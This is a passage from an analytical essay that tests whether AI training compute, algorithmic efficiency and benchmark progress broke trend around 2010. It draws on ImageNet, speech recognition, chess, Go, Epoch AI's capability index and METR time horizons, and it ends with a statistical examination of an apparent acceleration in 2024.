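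The newest series, Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, covers only 2023 to 2025, so it can't test for a break around 2010, but it shows how hardware can produce misleading breaks. It weights each chip by how much buyers spent on it. Price-performance grew by 49% a year over the whole period, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. It grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. A piecewise fit to these 12 quarters would probably find a sharp break caused by one generation of products.

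### The switch from CPUs to GPUs

The price-performance of ordinary processors (CPUs) had grown by about 0.13 orders of magnitude (OOM) per year since 1940, and that of GPUs grew by 0.12 OOM per year after 2006. Because the two rates are almost equal, researchers' move from CPUs to GPUs around 2010 would appear as a level shift, a one-time gain that neither trend captures.

The size of the speedup from GPUs is uncertain. In 2009 Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng reported that a GPU trained large neural networks up to 70 times faster than a dual-core CPU, which cut the time for one network from several weeks to about a day. In 2010 a group at Intel compared a GPU with a newer CPU on a range of demanding programs, optimising the code for both, and found that the GPU was 2.5 times faster on average. Intel sells CPUs, and the programs it tested were not mainly neural networks. Raina and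 colleagues reported their best case, against a weaker processor.

Both kinds of chip cost a few hundred dollars, so these ratios also roughly estimate the gain in price-performance. A tenfold gain is near the middle of the range on a log scale. It also lies between the 5-fold and 30-fold gaps in Sevilla and colleagues' trend lines when split at 2010 and 2012.

Even a large one-time gain from switching to GPUs could explain only part of the change in slope. If researchers had adopted GPUs evenly between 2010 and 2022, a 70-fold gain would have added 0.15 orders of magnitude (OOM) per year, about a third of the 0.48 increase. A sudden switch halfway through the period would have raised the fitted slope more, by 0.23 OOM per year. But according to OpenAI's history of the field, most results already used GPUs between 2012 and 2014, before the midpoint. A tenfold gain would have had about half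 as much effect as a 70-fold one.

GPUs may have mattered more by encouraging spending. Once a network that had needed weeks to train could train in a day, buying more chips for a bigger network became more attractive, and that effect would appear in the data as growth in spending.

### Spending per training run

Epoch AI found that most compute growth since 2010 came from spending, but it does not publish a breakdown. Subtracting growth in price-performance from growth in compute gives a rough breakdown. The table uses the 2022 regressions for compute, the long-run CPU trend for hardware before 2010, and the GPU trend afterwards.

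| OOM per year | 1952–2009 | 2010–2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 0.17 | 0.65 | +0.48 |
| Price-performance | 0.13 | 0.12 | −0.01 |
| Everything else | 0.04 | 0.53 | +0.49 |

"Everything else" includes hardware budgets, training time, utilisation and the move from CPUs to GPUs. It grew by about 10% a year before 2010 and by a factor of 3.4 a year afterwards. On these figures, the hardware trend explains none of the break.

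The result holds with other hardware estimates. Some studies of CPUs give growth of 0.19 OOM per year instead of 0.13. At that rate, everything other than hardware was shrinking slightly before 2010, so the break in its growth rate was larger. Using the fastest GPU estimate, 0.20, for the later period would reduce that break from 0.49 to 0.41 OOM per year.

Training GPT-3 took about 660,000 times as much compute as training AlexNet had less than eight years earlier. At Epoch AI's rate, hardware price-performance improved about ninefold in that time. More chips, longer training and more efficient use of the hardware must account for the remaining factor of roughly 75,000.

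Utilisation cannot have contributed much of this, because it cannot exceed 100%. A rise from 10% to 75%, the lowest and highest figures that Epoch AI and Sevilla and colleagues have used or measured, would add 0.07 OOM per year over 12 years.

Training time also has a practical limit. If a run takes too long, a developer who starts later with better chips and algorithms can overtake it. Epoch AI puts the longest worthwhile run at about nine months, roughly 45 times as long as AlexNet's six days. Lengthening runs that much over 12 years would add 0.14 OOM per year to growth in training compute.

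A cautious estimate starts from 0.53 OOM per year and subtracts the largest of these corrections: 0.07 for utilisation, 0.15 for a 70-fold gain from GPUs and 0.08 for faster low-precision arithmetic. This leaves 0.23 OOM per year, or about 70% a year, for growth in the cost of a run, including longer training. Growth before 2010 was nearer 10% a year. The true increase was probably larger, since the corrections are unlikely all to be at their maximum.

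The change in spending is still inferred from compute and hardware. No long series of costs per training run exists from before 2010, so an analyst cannot test spending for a break directly or date the change independently. Venture investment and company-wide budgets are separate series that also cover salaries, products and much else besides training.

The breaks in compute and spending per run are therefore largely the same break, in which developers began to increase their training budgets much faster.

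Training runs could soon stop getting longer, which would slow the growth in compute unless developers added chips faster. Epoch AI attributes about a third of that growth since 2018 to longer runs, a somewhat larger share than the rates since 2020 imply. It expects frontier runs to reach the nine-month limit around 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029.

### Algorithmic efficiency before deep learning

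Algorithmic efficiency determines how much a developer gets from training compute. A new method that halves the compute needed for a given result helps as much as doubling the budget. Because efficiency is not part of the formula for training compute, it could have had a separate break around 2010.

The main evidence on algorithmic progress before deep learning is Grace's 2013 study of six domains. In those domains, better algorithms contributed roughly 50% to 100% as much as better hardware. If hardware doubled in speed every two years, this implies algorithmic gains of 0.08 to 0.15 orders of magnitude (OOM) per year. At the faster pace Nordhaus measured for the decade from 1985, it implies gains of 0.16 to 0.32 OOM per year.

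These figures give only a rough baseline, because Grace's domains have little in common with neural networks and are not a random sample of computing problems. But they show that rapid algorithmic progress predates deep learning.

### Efficiency estimates since 2012

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found a 44-fold saving in compute, equivalent to a 1.7-fold saving each year. In *Algorithmic Progress in Computer Vision* (2022), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu fitted a statistical model to many image classifiers to separate the effects of compute, data and algorithms. They found that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months. Ho and colleagues applied a similar approach to language models, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* applied one to scores combined from many tests.

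| Estimate | Measured on | Years | Gain per year | OOM per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition | 2012–2019 | 1.7 times | 0.23 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image recognition | 2012–2022 | 2.5 times | 0.40 |
| Ho and colleagues | Language | 2012–2023 | 2.8 times | 0.45 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Many benchmarks | Recent models | 6 times | 0.78 |

Estimates published later are higher, but this is poor evidence that progress accelerated, because the tasks and methods differ and the periods overlap. The uncertainty is also large, with Erdil and Besiroglu's 95% interval for the halving time running from 4 to 25 months, equivalent to gains of 1.4 to 8 times a year.

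The sixfold estimate is the least certain. It assumes that a model's capability depends on compute in this way:

Capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the benefit from more compute, and b rises as algorithms improve. To estimate k, the paper compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, because models in a generation share a training recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so efficiency grew by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

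Small changes in k change the estimate a lot because k is in the exponent. The first two Llama generations imply 5-fold and 4-fold gains a year, while Llama 3.1 implies a 20-fold gain, each based on only four models. The paper calls the Llama 3.1 result suspicious but reports no strong reason to exclude it, so the full range runs from no gain to 50-fold a year. Tracking the models with the most efficient algorithms instead raised the central estimate to 9-fold a year, with a range of 3-fold to 40-fold.

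### Why a series from 2012 cannot show a break in 2010

A series that starts in 2012 can only show the slope after the supposed break. Adding observations from later years or using a more sophisticated test cannot reveal the slope before it.

Hernandez and Brown's series starts with AlexNet because it measures the compute that later networks need to match AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet. No earlier system had reached that accuracy with any amount of compute, so no earlier value can be calculated. Extending the fitted line backwards would only assume that efficiency improved at the same rate before AlexNet as after it.

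Researchers could build a longer series around an easier target, such as the error rate that AT&T's digit-reading networks achieved in the 1990s. For each later year, they would find the least compute needed to reach that rate with the methods then available. This would allow a test for a break in 2010, although the result would apply to only one simple task.

For now, the best comparison is between Grace's older domains and the later estimates for neural networks. Hernandez and Brown found 0.23 orders of magnitude per year, which is within the older domains' range of 0.08 to 0.32. The other estimates are higher, but their intervals overlap that range. Algorithmic progress may have sped up around 2010, but these data are also consistent with no break.

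### Gains that depend on scale

The estimates so far are calculated as if an algorithmic improvement saved the same proportion of compute in small and large runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to show how the savings could instead depend on the size of the run. A mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each input, might improve efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

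*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, found that some algorithmic efficiency gains depend on the amount of compute used. Ho and colleagues' work implied that efficiency rose about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed important innovations one at a time from small models, but this explained less than a factor of 10. Other innovations in the literature added less than another factor of 10. They then trained LSTMs and transformers at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. Extrapolating to the largest runs of 2023 brought the total gain to 6,930-fold.

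For small models, the gain over those 11 years was less than 100-fold, or under 0.18 OOM per year, which is no faster than in Grace's older domains. For the largest models, it was about 0.35 OOM per year.

Measured gains in algorithmic efficiency depend on model size, which complicates any search for a break in them. Every neural network from before 2010 was small by later standards, so the fairest comparison uses small models, for which later progress was slower. At the frontier, faster growth in compute would make measured efficiency rise faster even if researchers invented new methods at a constant rate. Some of the apparent improvement in algorithms would then result from the break in spending.

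It also weakens the division of progress into compute and algorithms. If the transformer's advantage appears only in large runs, the gain belongs to both factors. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assumes that efficiency gains are the same at every scale because there was too little data to test the alternative in detail.

### Compute and algorithms at the frontier in 2026

The balance between compute and algorithmic progress may have changed recently. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, released figures on the company's Claude models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) argues that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less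 than 10²⁶ FLOP, and that outsiders had typically overestimated their compute.

Compute for these models therefore grew modestly. Epoch AI's table lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If a model two years later used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, compute would have grown by less than a factor of two a year, well below the fivefold annual trend for frontier language models. If the 2024 estimate was too high, the true growth could have been faster.

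One of Kaplan's comparisons shows how much models can improve without a larger initial training run. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were equally good at predicting text before reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards a model for successful answers. Yet the newer model scored 140.5 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, against 130 for the older one. Epoch AI estimates that total training compute rose by only about a fifth between them.

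Vladimir Nesov notes in the discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, that the word "most" in Kaplan's claim does not rule out Anthropic's largest models having used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Final-run compute also excludes much of what goes into developing better algorithms. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the figures, Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it.

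If outside estimates of compute are too high for other developers as well, the estimated compute trend for the 2020s is too steep and estimates of algorithmic progress are too low. The effect on the 2010 break would be small, because even if the compute estimates had gradually drifted to ten times the true values by 2025, correcting them would lower the slope since 2010 by only 0.07 OOM per year.

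## Benchmark results before and after 2010

If the faster growth in training compute sped up AI progress, test scores should also have begun to improve faster at some point after 2010. The best-known evidence that they did comes from the ImageNet contest, in which programs had to name the object in a photograph. All teams had the same 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, and the organisers scored every entry on the same hidden test images. The main measure was top-5 error, the share of images for which the right category was not among a program's five guesses.

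### ImageNet on three scales

The winning scores up to 2014 come from the organisers' account, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), and the 2015 score comes from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). The last three columns give the improvement on the previous year. The odds of error are the number of wrong answers per right answer, so an error rate of 20% means odds of 0.25.

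| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Fall in error, points | Fall in log₁₀ error | Fall in log₁₀ odds of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% | – | – | – |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% | 2.4 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 9.4 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 4.7 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | 5.0 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.6% | 3.1 | 0.27 | 0.29 |

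AlexNet's team also submitted a version trained on extra images, which had an error of 15.3%.

In percentage points, AlexNet's improvement was about four times the previous year's, and no later winner came close to matching it. This looks like a level shift in 2012. On the log scale, AlexNet was the first of several large gains, and GoogLeNet and ResNet both improved by more. Error fell by 9% in the year to 2011 and then by an average of 39% a year until 2015, which looks like a slope break. The log-odds column shows almost the same pattern, because the odds of error are close to the error rate when errors are rare.

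One good reason to prefer the log scales is that a one-point drop in error halves the number of mistakes when the error rate is 2%, but hardly changes it when the rate is 50%. Error also cannot keep falling by nine points a year once it is below nine, so the raw scale makes every successful field appear to slow down. But no scale measures capability itself. A benchmark can usually rank two systems correctly, but the gap between their scores depends on the difficulty of the questions its designers happened to include.

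The change looks even larger when measured against human performance. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports a median error of 19% for five untrained people. Programs took more than 14 years to reach that level, counting from an early image-recognition network of 1998, and then only three years to overtake a trained annotator, who had an error of 5.1%. This contrast depends on where people fall on the scale. If the untrained people had had a median error of 30%, programs would have passed them by 2010.

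All of these scales show faster progress after 2011 than in the year before. Whether the change appears as a jump or a new slope depends on the scale, and no choice of scale makes up for having only one year as a baseline.

### AlexNet measured in years of earlier progress

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* (2020) estimates how far AlexNet was ahead of the previous trend. Error fell by 2.4 percentage points between the first two ImageNet contests and by 9.4 points the next year, with AlexNet. At the earlier rate, the second drop would have taken 3.9 years, so AlexNet arrived about three years early. The lead is four years on a log scale and six years if the measure is 1 divided by the error rate. AI Impacts was looking for jumps of more than ten years and concluded that AlexNet was not one.

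This conclusion rests on a line through two data points. Such a line always fits perfectly, so the fit gives no indication of how noisy the data are. AI Impacts itself calls the shape of the earlier trend "entirely ambiguous". If the 2011 winner's error had been one percentage point higher, AlexNet's lead would have been about six years on the raw scale and twelve on the reciprocal scale. If it had been one percentage point lower, the lead on the raw scale would have been a year and a half.

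Results from the 2012 contest can extend the baseline. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) reports that AlexNet was the contest's first deep learning entry and the only one that year, so the other entries show how older methods were progressing. The best of them, from the University of Tokyo, had an error of 26.2%. Older methods therefore improved by only one percentage point a year between 2010 and 2012, which put AlexNet ahead of them by about 10 years on the raw scale, 13 on the log scale and 17 on the reciprocal scale. With this baseline, AlexNet does pass the ten-year threshold on the two scales that AI Impacts considers more plausible.

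The longer baseline also has faults. The organisers changed the categories before both the 2011 and 2012 contests. Xerox's European laboratory, the 2011 winner, had a slightly higher error in 2012, which may mean that the new categories were harder. The number of teams also fell from 11 to 4 and then rose to 6, and the best of four entries is likely to be worse than the best of eleven. AlexNet's lead over its rivals is clear, so almost all the uncertainty is about the earlier trend. The 99.9% confidence interval for AlexNet's error was 16.0% to 16.8%, and the runner-up's was 25.7% to 26.7%.

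A formal search for a break would not help. Even Jaffe and Sherburn's lenient rule, which requires at least three observations on each side of a break, would prevent the search from testing for one between the 2011 and 2012 contests.

### Speech recognition since 1995

Speech recognition has a much longer record. Its standard measure is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. Since the 1990s, researchers have tested their systems on Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations between strangers.

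*The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015) gives the history up to its own result of 8.0%. The table adds results from 2011 (a Microsoft group), 2016 (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*) and 2020 (Tüske, Saon and colleagues, *Single headed attention based sequence-to-sequence model*).

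| Period | Word error rate | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–2000 | 43% to 19.3% | 15% |
| 2000–2004 | 19.3% to 15.2% | 6% |
| 2004–2011 | 15.2% to 16.1% | None |
| 2011–2016 | 16.1% to 5.8% | 18% |
| 2016–2020 | 5.8% to 4.7% | 5% |

The results for 1995 and 2004 come from different recordings, so rates calculated from them are rough. The other results all use the same test set from 2000. On that set, error fell by less than 2% a year from 2000 to 2011 and by 18% a year over the next five years.

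This is a large slope break if the comparison starts in 2000. If it starts in 1995, progress was only slightly faster in the deep learning years than in the late 1990s, and the unusual period is the slow one in between. Other speech tests also show rapid progress before deep learning. *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) reports that the lowest error on news broadcasts fell from 16.2% to 13.5% in a year, a relative drop of 17%. An analyst who looks for only one break in such a record could easily miss that the pace changed more than once.

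Researchers also measured speech recognition poorly during the slow years. Coding Horror's *Whatever Happened to Voice Recognition?* repeats the writer Robert Fortner's argument that accuracy reached 80% in 2001 and was no better in 2006. Mark Bahner, a commenter on Econlib (2010), replied that the Switchboard curve in Fortner's chart ended in 2002, so it could not show a long flat period. NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation*, a history of the official tests by the US standards agency that ran them, supports Bahner's point. It lists tests on telephone speech from 2002 to 2004 but only on meetings from 2005 to 2009. Progress had probably slowed, but the exact shape of the plateau is unknown.

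### The deep network results of 2011

Before 2010, the leading speech systems usually represented sounds with mixtures of bell curves, as Huang, Baker and Reddy (2014) describe in *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*. In 2011 the Microsoft group replaced this component with a network of seven hidden layers. Yu, Seide and Li (2012), in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, summarise the results:

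| System | Training speech | Error, 2000 test | Error, 2003 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older method, one pass | 309 hours | 23.6% | 27.4% |
| Deep network, one pass | 309 hours | 16.1% | 18.5% |
| Older method, several passes, adapted to each speaker | 2,000 hours | 17.1% | 18.6% |

The deep network made about a third fewer errors than an older system of the same kind, but it was barely better than the group's best older system. A chart of record scores would therefore show almost no change in 2011, even though the deep network was simpler than that best system and used less than a sixth of the training data. The record error rate fell afterwards, as other groups adopted the method and trained larger networks on more speech. By 2015, several groups were easily reaching error rates of 12% to 14%, according to Saon and colleagues.

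Depth itself mattered. A network with the same number of parameters but only one hidden layer had an error rate five percentage points higher.

In 2015 the IBM team extrapolated from past trends and expected computers to match people on Switchboard within a decade. Seventeen months later, Xiong and colleagues reported that their system had done so, but against a higher human error rate. IBM had used an old estimate of 4%, which Xiong and colleagues traced to a "personal communication". They measured professional transcribers' error rate at 5.9%, just above their own system's 5.8%. A later IBM experiment put human error at 5.1%, and Stolcke and Droppo (2017), in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*, call human error a moving target.

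The test was also narrow. It consists of 40 telephone conversations between native English speakers (*Speech Recognition Is Not Solved*, a 2017 essay). *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017) reports that 36 of the 40 test speakers also appear in the training data, so systems could learn their individual voices. By 2021, Tüske, Saon and Kingsbury considered the benchmark practically exhausted (*On the limit of English conversational speech recognition*). The slowdown after 2016 is therefore weak evidence that speech recognition in general improved more slowly.

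### Object detection, handwritten digits and translation

Object detection requires a program to find every object in a picture and draw a box around it. The usual score, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed objects and false alarms. PASCAL VOC, an annual contest that began in 2005, provided the main test sets. Eckersley and Nasser (2017), in *Measuring the Progress of AI Research*, a collection of results by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, include papers that used two of them:

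| Best score in papers from | 2007 test set | 2010 test set |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 35.4 | 36.8 |
| 2011 | 36.0 | 34.1 |
| 2012 | 43.7 | 33.1 |
| 2013 | 41.7 | 40.4 |
| 2014 | 59.2 | 53.7 |

Both series jump in 2014, when deep networks reached these benchmarks, two years after AlexNet. The calculation AI Impacts used, applied here with the record's average rise from 2010 to 2013 as the baseline, puts the jump at about five years of progress on the 2007 test set and ten on the 2010 set. A series that starts in 2010 can show when this jump happened, but not whether the pace of progress had already changed in 2010.

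The 2014 systems could also train on outside images, which most of the earlier ones could not. ImageNet's own detection contest helps show how much extra training images mattered. Its winning score rose from 22.6 in 2013 to 43.9 in 2014, while its training set grew. Russakovsky and colleagues found that retraining existing methods on more images typically added only one to four points, so better methods must account for most of the rise.

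MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, is one of the few image benchmarks with a long history before 2010. The lowest published error rate was 0.7% in 1998, 0.39% in 2006, 0.35% in 2010 and 0.23% in 2012. It fell by about 7% a year before 2006 and 8% a year afterwards, with no visible break. The 1998 and 2006 records were already set by neural networks, so there was little reason for the trend to change when other fields adopted them. There was also little room left for improvement. The test set has 10,000 images, so the gain between 2006 and 2010 amounts to four digits, which could easily be chance.

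Machine translation is harder to test for a break. Its most common score, BLEU, counts how many short word sequences a translation shares with a professional one, and scores on different texts are not comparable. Eckersley and Nasser's main series use test sets from 2014 and 2015, which are too late to show a change in 2010 but do show roughly when neural networks overtook older methods. On the 2014 English-to-French test, an early neural system scored 34.8, while the best older system scored 37.0. The transformer reached 41.8 in 2017. If translation had a break, it probably came in the mid-2010s.

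### Chess and Go

Chess ratings avoid some of these problems, because a program's rating comes from games against opponents and has no fixed maximum. Grace (2013) found that chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades. The main irregularity near 2010 is a hardware-related jump in 2008, and the slope shows no lasting change at 2010. Chess is a useful comparison because deep networks had little influence on the strongest programs until AlphaZero in 2017. Stockfish, the leading conventional program, added a neural network only in 2020.

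Computer Go improved sharply in 2015 rather than around 2010. Grace found that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades, where a stone is one step in the amateur ranking and handicap system. DeepMind rated its strongest version of AlphaGo at about 3,140 Elo, against 1,929 for the best rival program. A gap of 1,200 points implies odds of roughly 1,000 to 1 in a single game. Even the version that ran on one computer won 494 of 495 games against other programs. AlphaGo used far more hardware than its rivals usually did, so the gap reflects hardware as well as better methods.

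### Why so few benchmarks cross 2010

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains that benchmarks saturate quickly because they can separate systems only while those systems get some questions right and others wrong. ImageNet's classification contest ran from 2010 to 2017, when the winner's error rate was 2.25% and the organisers retired the contest. The error rate had fallen by only about 21% a year since 2015, roughly half the earlier pace, but by then few errors remained.

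Researchers move on to harder tests over time. Xiong and colleagues describe how US government programmes took speech recognition from small vocabularies to newspaper text, then to news broadcasts and finally to telephone calls. Each move raised the error rate, so a chart that joined the tests would make progress look like failure. Treating the tests separately leaves several short series, most of which begin when designers think improvement is possible. The early years of a new test are therefore likely to show faster progress than the field as a whole.

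ImageNet does not fit that pattern neatly, since many researchers doubted that it would be useful. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* quotes its creator, Fei-Fei Li, recalling that "people did not believe in data" before it existed. ImageNet also helped cause the improvement it measured, because it supplied the training images for AlexNet. AlexNet was similar in design to networks from the 1990s, but it had about 1,000 times as many parameters as one from 1998 and needed a very large set of labelled images to train them.

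Hindsight also biases the selection of benchmarks. ImageNet is famous partly because results on it improved sharply in 2012, and a researcher who collects well-known benchmarks will tend to find those with large jumps. Eckersley and Nasser's project tried to cover the field more systematically, but it has not been updated since 2017.

### One date or several

The changes fall on different dates:

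| Field | Earlier pace | Later pace | Date of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Error fell 7% a year, 1998–2006 | 8% a year, 2006–2012 | None visible |
| Chess | About 50 Elo a year | Roughly the same | None visible near 2010, apart from the 2008 jump |
| Speech | Error fell 2% a year, 2000–2011 | 18% a year, 2011–2016 | 2011 or soon after |
| Image classification | Error fell 9%, 2010–2011 | 39% a year, 2011–2015 | 2012 |
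| Object detection, 2010 test set | Up 1.2 points a year, 2010–2013 | Up 13 points in a year | 2014 |
| Translation | Unknown on the same test | Up 1.6 points a year, 2014–2017 | Probably mid-decade |
| Go | About one stone a year | About 1,200 Elo at once | 2015 |

Only speech recognition, digit recognition, chess and Go have enough results from before 2010 to compare progress before and after that year. Of these, only speech recognition changed pace close to 2010. The dates for the other three are approximate, but an error of a year or two would not make the dates coincide.

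The fields sped up in different years, which fits better with a method that spread from field to field than with a cause they all shared, such as cheaper computing or a general increase in funding. Each field would have sped up when its researchers learned to use deep networks. In that case, 2010 is the wrong breakpoint for most individual benchmarks, even if it is a good one for training compute. If every field had changed in the same year, a shared cause would be the most likely explanation, and a forecaster could reasonably discard earlier data for all of them.

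A shared cause could still produce staggered dates if some tasks needed more compute than others. By Epoch AI's estimates, the October 2015 version of AlphaGo used nearly 800 times as much training compute as AlexNet. Steadily growing compute would have made image recognition possible first and strong Go play later, even if ideas spread without delay. Benchmark dates alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

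Averaging across fields can also hide breaks that occur in different years. Suppose error falls by 2% a year in three fields, and this rate rises to 18% in 2011 in the first field, 2012 in the second and 2014 in the third. The average rate then rises from 2% to about 7% in 2011, 13% in 2012 and 18% in 2014. With noisy data and more fields, these steps would look like a smooth acceleration, even though every field had an abrupt break.

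## Composite capability measures and the 2024 acceleration

Because single benchmarks saturate quickly, researchers have built measures that combine many tests or tasks into one series. The best known are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and the time horizons published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Neither goes back far enough to test for a break in 2010, but analysts have tested both for a break in 2024. Those tests are the best documented of their kind for any capability series.

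### From benchmark scores to one scale

ECI is based on a formula from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which predicts a model's score on a benchmark from three numbers:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how sharply scores rise with capability. The sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If the slope is 1, a model one unit below the difficulty scores 27%, and a model two units above it scores 88%.

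The formula can be used to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Suppose an easy benchmark and a hard one both have a slope of 1. Model A scores 50% on the easy benchmark and model B scores 88%, so B is two units more capable. If B then scores 27% on the hard benchmark, that benchmark is one unit above B and three units above A. A later model that scores 50% on the hard benchmark must be three units more capable than A, even if it was never run on the easy one.

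A computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by minimising the errors in the predicted scores. The paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. The fit does not use release dates or training compute.

Shifting or stretching the whole ECI scale does not change the scores the formula predicts, so Epoch AI has to choose the zero and the unit. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which makes one ECI point a twentieth of the gap between them.

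This method requires models from different years to share benchmarks. The oldest benchmark in the paper's collection dates from 2016, so none has scores from 2010. Most systems of that time also did only one task, so an image classifier, for example, could not be scored on a reading test. The regular ECI begins in 2023. To look further back, Epoch AI included older models with as few as three benchmark scores, but went back only to December 2021 because it had only two data points for 2019 and 2020.

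### Time horizons

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. The underlying formula resembles the one for ECI, with the logarithm of human working time in place of difficulty:

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The tasks are mostly software problems, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as much "cleaner" than real work.

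The horizon rose from about 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 5 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 and almost 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. METR (2026) puts the average doubling time since 2019 at 196 days. It revised its tasks in January 2026 but did not retest models from before 2023, so the earliest part of the series still relies on the old tasks.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the capability score predicts the logarithm of the time horizon with an R² of 0.85. Linear growth in ECI therefore corresponds roughly to exponential growth in time horizons.

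### The break of April 2024

In December 2025, Epoch AI tested ECI for a break. From 149 models, it kept the 17 that had scored higher than every earlier model. It then compared a single straight line with two lines joined at a breakpoint, trying 5,000 possible dates. The best fit put the breakpoint at 8 April 2024. The frontier rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 points per year after it.

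The broken line had a BIC of 47.0, compared with 50.4 for the straight line. Epoch AI counted the break date as a parameter and calculated odds of 5.7 to 1 in favour of the break. It also resampled the frontier points 2,000 times, and the break had the better BIC in about 80% of the samples. Because the resamples come from data that already bend, this figure shows how much the result depends on individual models, not the probability that the break is real or how often a steady trend would produce a similar bend by chance. In the simulations described earlier, a similar detector found an acceleration in 38% of the cases that had none.

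Resampling also gave a 90% interval of March 2023 to August 2024 for the break date. The interval for the ratio of the slopes was 1.3 to 3.1, so the rate of progress may have increased by anywhere from about 30% to about 210%.

The trend before the break is the weakest part of the evidence. Only six of the 17 points come before April 2024, and four of those fall between December 2021 and March 2022. Epoch AI's scores for the leading models show an uneven pace:

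| Period | Leading model at start and end | ECI | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 – March 2023 | Gopher to GPT-4 | 104.0 to 125.8 | 17 |
| March 2023 – April 2024 | GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo | 125.8 to 127.3 | 1 |
| April 2024 – November 2025 | GPT-4 Turbo to Gemini 3 Pro | 127.3 to 154.0 | 17 |

On these scores, progress before GPT-4 was as fast as progress after the break, with a slow year in between. But the early scores are very uncertain. The interval for Gopher runs from 82 to 110, and starting instead from GLaM, a Google model released five days later, lowers the rate before GPT-4 to 13 points a year.

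Epoch AI reports that excluding models from before 2023 does not substantially change its conclusions. But without those models, the series begins with GPT-4, at the start of the slow year, which makes an acceleration easier to find. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports a slope ratio of 1.95 with data from 2023 onwards and about 1.7 with the older models included.

Epoch AI also compared the break only with a straight line. A parabola fitted to the same 17 points falls between the two:

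| Trend | Parameters | BIC |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | 50.4 |
| Parabola | 3 | 48.6 |
| Two joined lines | 4 | 47.0 |

The break model's advantage over the parabola is only 1.6, which corresponds to odds of about 2 to 1. These data are better evidence that progress accelerated than that it accelerated suddenly.

### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares a wider range of trends: a straight line, a line with a possible break, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and five curves that bend upwards. Reasoning models work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering, and developers train them partly with reinforcement learning. The first ones, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, came out in September 2024.

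Epoch AI judged each curve by its forecasts. It fitted the curve to the early data, predicted the results of the next six months, then added one observation and repeated the process. For ECI, the first forecast used data up to June 2024. Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways, partly because a run of frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is. The main conclusions held in all four versions.

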